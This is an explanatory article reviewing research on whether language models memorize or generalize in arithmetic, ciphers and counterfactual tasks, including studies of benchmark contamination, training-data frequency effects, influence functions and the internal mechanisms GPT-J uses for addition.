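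With o1, the gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. Earlier models had done far worse at making acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, for example, but o1 scored 99.9% and 100%. Scores this high leave little room for a difference to show, so the team made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It also did better on rot-13 than on rot-12 when the hidden message was an unlikely one, but not when it was a likely one.

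Output probability still affected accuracy. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. This gap was 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4, so training for reasoning raised accuracy everywhere without narrowing the gap. o1 also tended to write more intermediate text when the answer was improbable. It wrote far more for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, even though its scores were nearly identical, so tasks with similar accuracy can still differ in difficulty.

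*Strategy-Induct* (2026) provides partial evidence on later reasoning models. It describes a method for generating better task instructions. On shift ciphers, the method helped most with the less common shifts, perhaps because the instructions explained how to wrap around from one end of the alphabet to the other. It also helped weaker reasoning models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini at its low setting, so they had not mastered ciphers either. Both models date from around the start of 2025 and are well behind current ones.

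### Counting lists from one

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, using what they call counterfactual tasks. These are variants of familiar tasks that need the same method under a less common rule. A model with a general method should do about as well on both versions, while one that learned a procedure tied to the usual rule should do worse on the variant.

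One of their 11 tasks uses the programming language Python, which numbers list items from zero. In the list [red, green, blue], item 1 is therefore green. The researchers described an imaginary language, ThonPy, that is identical except that it counts from one, as R and MATLAB do, so item 1 is red. GPT-4 had to predict the output of short programs. Reasoning step by step, it got 73.5% right under the usual rule and 24.8% under the new one.

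To check whether GPT-4 had understood the new rule, the team tested it on much simpler ThonPy programs, such as looking up one item in a list, and it got 90.9% of these right. Small errors add up in longer programs. If each lookup failed independently 9.1% of the time, a program with about a dozen lookups would be enough to explain the whole drop. GPT-4's slips back to counting from zero are still a sign that the familiar rule strongly influences its answers, but they don't show that it lacks a method for the unfamiliar one.

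The arithmetic results show more clearly how much a rule's familiarity matters. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers in base 10, the everyday system, and in four other bases. In base 9, for example, the number after 8 is written 10.

| Base | Direct answer | Step by step | Step by step, with 16 solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
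| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

*GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit addition, in percent, from Wu and colleagues.*

Bases 9 and 11 are closest to base 10, but GPT-4 did worse in them than in bases 8 and 16, which are more common in computing. This is the same pattern Razeghi found, but with the frequency of the rule instead of the number. Sixteen examples raised base-9 accuracy from 38.6% to 88.4% (last column), which a model that could only recite base-10 sums couldn't have done.

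Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting "can co-exist in a continuum". GPT-4 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, and models that did better on the usual version of a task tended to do better on the altered version too. Mitchell took a similar view of Razeghi's study. Wu and colleagues say that study points to "overfitting and memorization effects", which goes further than the study itself, since it made no causal claim.

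They concede that there may be no objective measure of difficulty, and that base 11, for instance, needs an extra digit. They also suspect that people would cope with the altered rules given enough time, but they didn't test this on anyone.

### Leaked questions and familiar terms

A model can also do well on a test because its training data contained the questions, which researchers call contamination. OpenAI checked GPT-3 for this by searching for 13-word sequences that test items shared with the training data. For arithmetic, it searched for written-out sums, found few, and took this as a sign that the model wasn't relying on memorization. Razeghi and colleagues criticized these checks for missing effects at the level of single numbers. "What is 24 times 18?" has only five words, so it can't contain a 13-word match. A search for whole sums could find a leaked answer, but it wouldn't measure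 how familiar the model was with 24.

Testers can replace a leaked question, but any new question about 24 still contains that familiar number. A fresh test therefore rules out exact recall of its questions, but a model could pass it and still do worse with rarer numbers.

Leaked questions are hard to find by matching words. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that paraphrases, translations and written-up solutions can carry a question into the training data without repeating its wording. New tests also don't stay new for long. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people quickly copy them into code repositories, forums and other datasets.

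Testing a model on questions written after its training ended avoids this problem, because it can't have memorized them. In March 2023 the programmer Horace He tried GPT-4 on some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. It solved 10 out of 10 from before 2021 and 0 out of 10 recent ones. If the problems were equally hard and GPT-4 could solve half of them, the chance that those would be exactly the 10 older ones would be less than one in 180,000. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the newer problems may have been harder or less like standard exercises. The result also doesn't show whether GPT-4 recalled the solutions or had practiced on many similar problems.

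### Rewriting a school mathematics test

Two studies from 2024 made the comparison more carefully, using GSM8K, a popular set of school-level word problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write roughly 1,200 new problems without help from a language model. They matched the new set, GSM1k, to the original on features such as the number of steps and how often people solved the problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k in the final version of the paper (the first version reported 13). The leading models scored about the same on both sets.

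Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that some of them had partly memorized it. But the relationship was moderate, so leaked questions are probably not the whole explanation. Training a model on many problems in the style of GSM8K could produce a gap even if no questions leaked. Even the models with large gaps solved many problems that they couldn't have seen.

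Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple built *GSM-Symbolic* by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates and making 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models' accuracy fell, and changing the numbers lowered it more than changing the names, but GPT-4o lost less than one point. Accuracy dropped much more, by up to 65%, when the team added a remark that sounded relevant but wasn't. For example, they added to a problem about picking kiwis that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five.

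Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied that for most of the models, the drop in scores after names and numbers were changed was small enough to be due to chance. They also noted that the new numbers tended to be larger than the originals, which makes the calculations harder. Larger numbers are also usually rarer in text, so the study has the same confounder as Razeghi's. The irrelevant remarks test whether a model can ignore a distraction, and a model could fail at that without having memorized anything.

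### The Qwen models and a leaked mathematics test

In 2025, researchers found contamination in work on reasoning models. Rulin Shao and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-Math, an open model from Alibaba, improved on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, even when its additional training rewarded random answers. Mingqi Wu and colleagues suspected that the model had already memorized the test, so they gave it the first 60% of each problem and had it generate the rest. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, but almost none of the problems that appeared after its training.

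Mingqi Wu's team then generated new arithmetic problems that couldn't have leaked into the model's training data. Rewarding correct answers helped the model consistently on these problems, but random rewards did not. Shao's team had explained the gains differently, suggesting that any reward made the model write out its reasoning as computer code more often, which it already tended to do. Both explanations could be partly right, since a model can have memorized some of the answers and also benefit from reasoning in code.

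In a November 2026 audit, Anand examined the completion test. A model might finish a problem correctly because the ending is easy to guess. Anand ran the test on seven open models, including two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models but not Qwen2.5-Math. As a control, he used 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American mathematics contest. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models.

The models reproduced far more of the problems when less text was left to complete. Some researchers count a completion as memorized if it overlaps heavily with the original, even if it isn't identical. By that standard, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had memorized 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems with eight or fewer words left, but 5.5% of those with 25 or more. When Anand gave the models 80% of each AIME problem, they completed 8.6% of the problems word for word, often because only a stock phrase such as "Find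 m+n" remained. When given 60% or less, they completed none word for word.

The 54.6% figure is reliable because it comes from the stricter standard, with 60% of the problem given. MATH-500 endings may be easier to guess than AIME ones, but guessing can't account for much of the figure, since the models from outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family completed at most 3% of the MATH-500 problems under the same conditions.

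Anand also found that the test may miss contamination. Two of his models, made by training Qwen2.5-Math further on another model's output, could complete hardly any of the problems. They may have kept some benefit from the leaked problems while losing the ability to recite them, though he didn't show that they had. A model's failure to complete the problems is therefore weak evidence that it never saw them.

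More recent models also show possible signs of contamination. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test that hides one of the wrong answers in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. The exact wording of a wrong answer rarely follows from the question, so a match suggests that the model has memorized it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reproduced the hidden answer much less often on newly generated problems than on established tests. Some wrong answers follow a pattern, however, and the researchers suspect that this let the models guess a few on the new problems.

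## Evidence from larger and later models

Razeghi's result fits at least three accounts of how GPT-J did arithmetic. The model might have recalled whole sums and products, assembled answers from looser patterns, or used a general method that worked less well on rarer numbers. Accuracy scores alone can't distinguish between them. Since 2022, researchers have compared models' probabilities with counts from the training data, traced answers to individual documents, and examined the computation inside several networks, including GPT-J.

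### Facts, translation and reasoning

In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) examined how closely a model's probabilities follow the frequencies in its training data. They tested Pythia models with 13 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. They call a close match "distributional memorization", which is memorization in the looser sense because the model need not have stored any particular passage.

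The team first collected pairs of related phrases, one from a question and one from its correct answer. In a translation task, a pair might be a French phrase and its English equivalent. They counted how often both phrases appear in the same document in the Pile and divided by the count of the first:

P(answer phrase | question phrase) = count(both in one document) / count(question phrase)

They then recorded the probability the model gave to the answer phrase, ranked all the pairs by each of the two probabilities, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model's ranking is identical to the ranking based on the counts.

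| Test | Do the model's probabilities follow the counts? | Change in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | Yes, with a correlation above 0.35 | Closer match |
| MMLU, knowledge subjects | Yes, with a correlation above 0.25 | Looser match |
| MMLU, reasoning subjects | Yes, but generally less closely | Looser match |
| WMT (translation) | No significant correlation | More phrase pairs that never occur together in the Pile |
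| GSM8K (school mathematics) | No significant correlation | More disagreement between the rankings |

*Results for Pythia models, from Wang and colleagues. The correlations are for the phrase length that gave the closest match. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.*

Trivia questions require little reasoning, so a larger model improves mainly by storing more of its training data. In translation, a model can build new phrases from parts that appeared in that data. Wang and colleagues also estimated how much individual training documents affected the models' answers. As the models grew, this influence rose slightly for trivia and fell for translation and MMLU. They suggest that MMLU's knowledge questions behave differently from trivia because the questions cover more specialized facts, which a model can recall only by departing from the raw frequencies in its training data.

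In models with more than 410 million parameters, scores on all four tests tended to rise with the number of related phrase pairs in the Pile. This resembles Razeghi's correlation, and it appeared even in translation, where the models' probabilities did not follow the counts. Wang and colleagues think more relevant text may improve a general skill. If so, an accuracy gap like Razeghi's doesn't show that a model is copying the frequencies in its data.

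The evidence on reasoning is weaker than the evidence on facts. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so the team had to score how closely the models' written steps resembled the correct ones. The team also defined generalization as the opposite of distributional memorization, so a model with erratic probabilities would count as generalizing well. In another experiment, they reworded the instructions to make them either more similar to the Pile or less similar. Trivia accuracy was up to 19 percentage points higher with the familiar wording than with the unfamiliar wording. On GSM8K, the unfamiliar wording did better, but only by 0.1 to 1.6 points.

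### Tracing answers to training documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the documents behind a model's answers. They used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Ideally they would have removed one document at a time, retrained the model and checked how the probability of each answer changed. That would be far too expensive, so they estimated the change with a formula called an influence function:

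influence(d) ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(d)

Here ∇L(d) describes how small changes to the model's parameters affect its error on document d, and ∇f describes how the same changes affect the log-probability of the answer. H describes how the error on all the training data curves around the trained parameters, which determines how far one more document could move them. A high score means training on the document probably made the answer more likely.

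The team scored five million documents against 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. The models wrote out their steps.

Documents that influenced one reasoning question tended to influence others of the same type. For two questions with the same steps and layout but different numbers, the correlation between the documents' influence scores was 0.89. For pairs of factual questions, it averaged 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.03 in the larger. Layout explained some of the similarity, since the correlation was 0.55 for two questions that shared a task but not a layout. For linear equations, the correlation averaged only 0.16.

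Next, the researchers looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents. Among the factual questions that the models answered correctly, they found the answer for 55% with the 7B model and 30% with the 35B model. For correctly answered reasoning questions, they found it for 7.4% and none. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found the answer to at least one step elsewhere in the sample, in documents that ranked lower. The top documents for reasoning questions more often showed how to solve the problem than gave the answer. A formula or piece of code for calculating slopes appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger.

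Ruis and colleagues wrote in a blog post on the study that they began the project expecting to find leaked answers or some other kind of retrieval. The results are evidence against exact recall as the usual source of these answers. They acknowledge that they sampled only a small part of the training data, so influential documents containing the answers could lie outside the sample, but they consider this unlikely because the answers inside it had so little influence. It is harder to explain why the two models' scores for the same slope questions were almost uncorrelated, at 0.03. If both models learned slopes from the same kinds of explanation, their scores should overlap more, although six of the documents that explain slopes did rank highly for both.

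The choice of questions also limits what the study can show about Razeghi's finding. Ruis and colleagues used only types of problem that a model solved at least 80% of the time, a threshold that GPT-J's multiplication accuracy of 25.5% would not have met. Their two-step arithmetic used numbers from 0 to 20. The study therefore shows that models can learn a procedure from text, but not that they use one whenever they attempt arithmetic. Ruis and colleagues cite Razeghi's study among the evidence that reasoning is brittle, and they don't claim that reasoning is independent of pretraining statistics. They also found no sign that learning one type of problem, such as linear equations, helped with another, such as slopes.

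### How GPT-J adds

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the model that Razeghi had tested. They gave GPT-J all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, and it got 80.5% right, almost the same as the 80.6% in Razeghi's two-example test. Inside the network, they found that they could describe the representation of a number a as

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

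The first term places the number on a line. Each cosine and sine pair places it on a dial that makes a full turn every T numbers, and the matrix C maps these positions to the network's activations. To add 45 to 23, the model in effect turns the dials. The T = 10 dial moves from 3 to 8 and the T = 100 dial moves from 23 to 68, and together they identify 68. Later layers turn this representation into an answer.

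To test whether GPT-J uses these dials, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it an addition problem and replaced its representation of the first number with one their formula produced for a different number. This pushed the model toward the answer for the new number about 86% as strongly as inserting the model's own representation of that number did. They don't know exactly how the network combines the two numbers.

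GPT-J's mistakes also fit this account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. An answer that is off by ten still has the right position on the dials for 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the last stage, in which the model converts the result into an answer, and found no sign that failures to carry caused them. The last stage was also biased toward smaller numbers, so GPT-J did worse at adding large numbers.

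A model can therefore have a general method and still show a frequency gap. Large numbers are usually rarer in text, so GPT-J's bias toward small answers would produce a gap in addition even if frequency had no effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't count how often numbers occur, so nobody knows how much of Razeghi's 29.2-point addition gap this bias explains. The bias can hardly explain why GPT-J multiplied much better by 24 than by 23. Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't study products of two varying numbers, where Razeghi's gaps were largest. When GPT-J multiplied by 1.5, the helix captured less of what the model used than a generic statistical summary did.

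### Many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues describe the process differently in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They worked mainly on Llama3-8B, a newer open model from Meta, and got similar results for GPT-J. They found that individual neurons act like simple rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to features such as an even first number. Each neuron makes some answers slightly more likely, and the model answers 158 because many of these rules favor it.

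In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic. Disabling the neurons whose rules applied to a problem reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of other neurons. The team concludes that models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization" but a "bag of heuristics". By memorization they mean storing problems with their answers, though they also describe the rules as memorized, which is closer to the looser sense of the word.

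The two accounts overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Rules about last digits and remainders capture much the same features as the dials, and rules about ranges resemble positions on the line. Whether a large set of such rules counts as an algorithm is partly a matter of definition. But GPT-J's method was clearly limited. The model got only 23% of additions right in Nikankin's test, which used numbers up to 300, though the test's sparser prompt probably also lowered the score.

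When Llama3-8B got a problem wrong, plenty of rules applied, but together they gave the right answer too little support. Nobody appears to have checked whether this support is weaker for rarer numbers, as it might be if a model represents those numbers less precisely. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that imprecise representations explain some arithmetic errors, and that correcting the representations improves accuracy. One of the models it covers, OLMo 2 32B, does not represent numbers in the usual wave-like pattern, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

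*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models represent rare numbers more noisily because they have had fewer examples to learn from. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) provides related evidence for names. Researchers fitted a method on OLMo-7B, then applied it to features of GPT-J's internal representations to estimate how often pairs such as John Lennon and the Beatles occur in GPT-J's training data.

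If numbers behave the same way, frequency would affect how well a general method works. Razeghi and her coauthors had answered a similar objection by saying that even the rarest numbers appeared millions of times in GPT-J's training data. That may be enough for a model to recognize a number but not to calculate with it precisely.

### Why multiplication is hard to learn

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, offer an explanation of errors that doesn't involve frequency. Number the digits of a and b from the right, starting at zero. Digit k of the product, c_k, and the carry to the next digit, r_k, are then

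s_k = sum of a_i × b_j over all i + j = k

c_k = (s_k + r_{k−1}) mod 10

r_k = (s_k + r_{k−1}) divided by 10, rounded down

For 24 × 18, the last digit comes from 4 × 8 = 32, so it is 2 with 3 to carry. The middle digit comes from 2 × 8 + 4 × 1 + 3 = 23, so it is 3 with 2 to carry, and the first digit is 2 × 1 + 2 = 4. In longer products, the middle digits depend on many of these small multiplications, and the model has to keep track of them all.

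The team trained small networks from scratch to multiply four-digit numbers. With ordinary training, a network got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of whole products, because it never learned the middle digits. Another network reached 100% after training on examples that at first included the intermediate steps, which the researchers gradually removed. A third reached 99% when they also trained it to predict running totals. None of these networks was trained on ordinary text, so the frequency of numbers on the internet can't explain the first network's failure.

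This may help explain why GPT-J multiplied so much worse than it added. It could also account for part of the frequency gap, since many common numbers have one digit or end in zero, and multiplying by them takes fewer small multiplications. It doesn't explain the difference between 23 and 24. The comparison with Bai's networks is also loose, because GPT-J reads each number up to 361 as a single token, while Bai's networks read one digit at a time.

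*Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a University of Chicago news article about the study, claims more broadly that "even state-of-the-art systems fail" at four-digit multiplication. But the networks that failed in these experiments had only two or twelve layers. Bai and colleagues themselves mention newer commercial models that succeed, possibly with tools, and a two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% after further training.

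Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, objects that multiplication is hard only because researchers present it as a single line of digits. Wei laid out binary numbers on a grid and trained a 321-parameter network that took only neighboring cells as input. After training on numbers of up to six bits, it correctly multiplied numbers of 4,096 bits. But the grid already contained the products of individual digits, and Wei trained the network on the correct next step of the procedure. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, failed on longer numbers even with the same grid. The experiment shows that the layout matters a great deal, but not that a language model could easily learn the method from text.

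### What Δ can show at high accuracy

Newer models make few mistakes on simple arithmetic, which limits how large Razeghi's performance gap can be. Suppose that every number appears in the same number of questions and that mean accuracy is A. The rarest tenth of numbers then accounts for a tenth of the results, and its errors can't exceed the total:

(1 − Acc(bottom 10%)) / 10 ≤ 1 − A

Accuracy on the most common tenth can't exceed 1, so

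Δ ≤ 1 − Acc(bottom 10%) ≤ 10(1 − A)

At 99% accuracy, the gap can be at most 10 points, even if every mistake involves the rarest numbers. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's additions right, so its gap could not have exceeded 20 points, compared with GPT-J's 29.2, however much it depended on frequency. The same limit applies to GPT-J's one gap of zero in 2022. With eight examples, it converted decades into years with 99.6% accuracy, so its gap could not have exceeded about four points, and the reported zero is little evidence about its method.

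A vanished gap may therefore show only that the test has become too easy. Comparing error rates would help, because if a model got 5% of questions wrong for the rarest numbers and 0.5% wrong for the most common, Δ would be only 4.5 points, but errors would be ten times as frequent for the rarest numbers. Researchers could also use longer numbers, much as McCoy's team had to make some tasks harder to see differences in o1.

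No published study appears to have repeated Razeghi's test on a 2025 or 2026 model with public training data. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) comes close. It estimated how often additions of numbers below 100 occur in the training data of OLMo-7B and tracked how well the model learned to complete them, but it counted the task as a whole rather than the individual numbers. Chan and colleagues tested the effect of frequency in models of up to 32 billion parameters, but on comparisons. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a version of OLMo-2-1B solved mathematical problems more complex than any it had seen in training, with 40% accuracy on those that took five or six steps. This is evidence of generalization in a small open model, but the experiment did not compare common numbers with rare ones.
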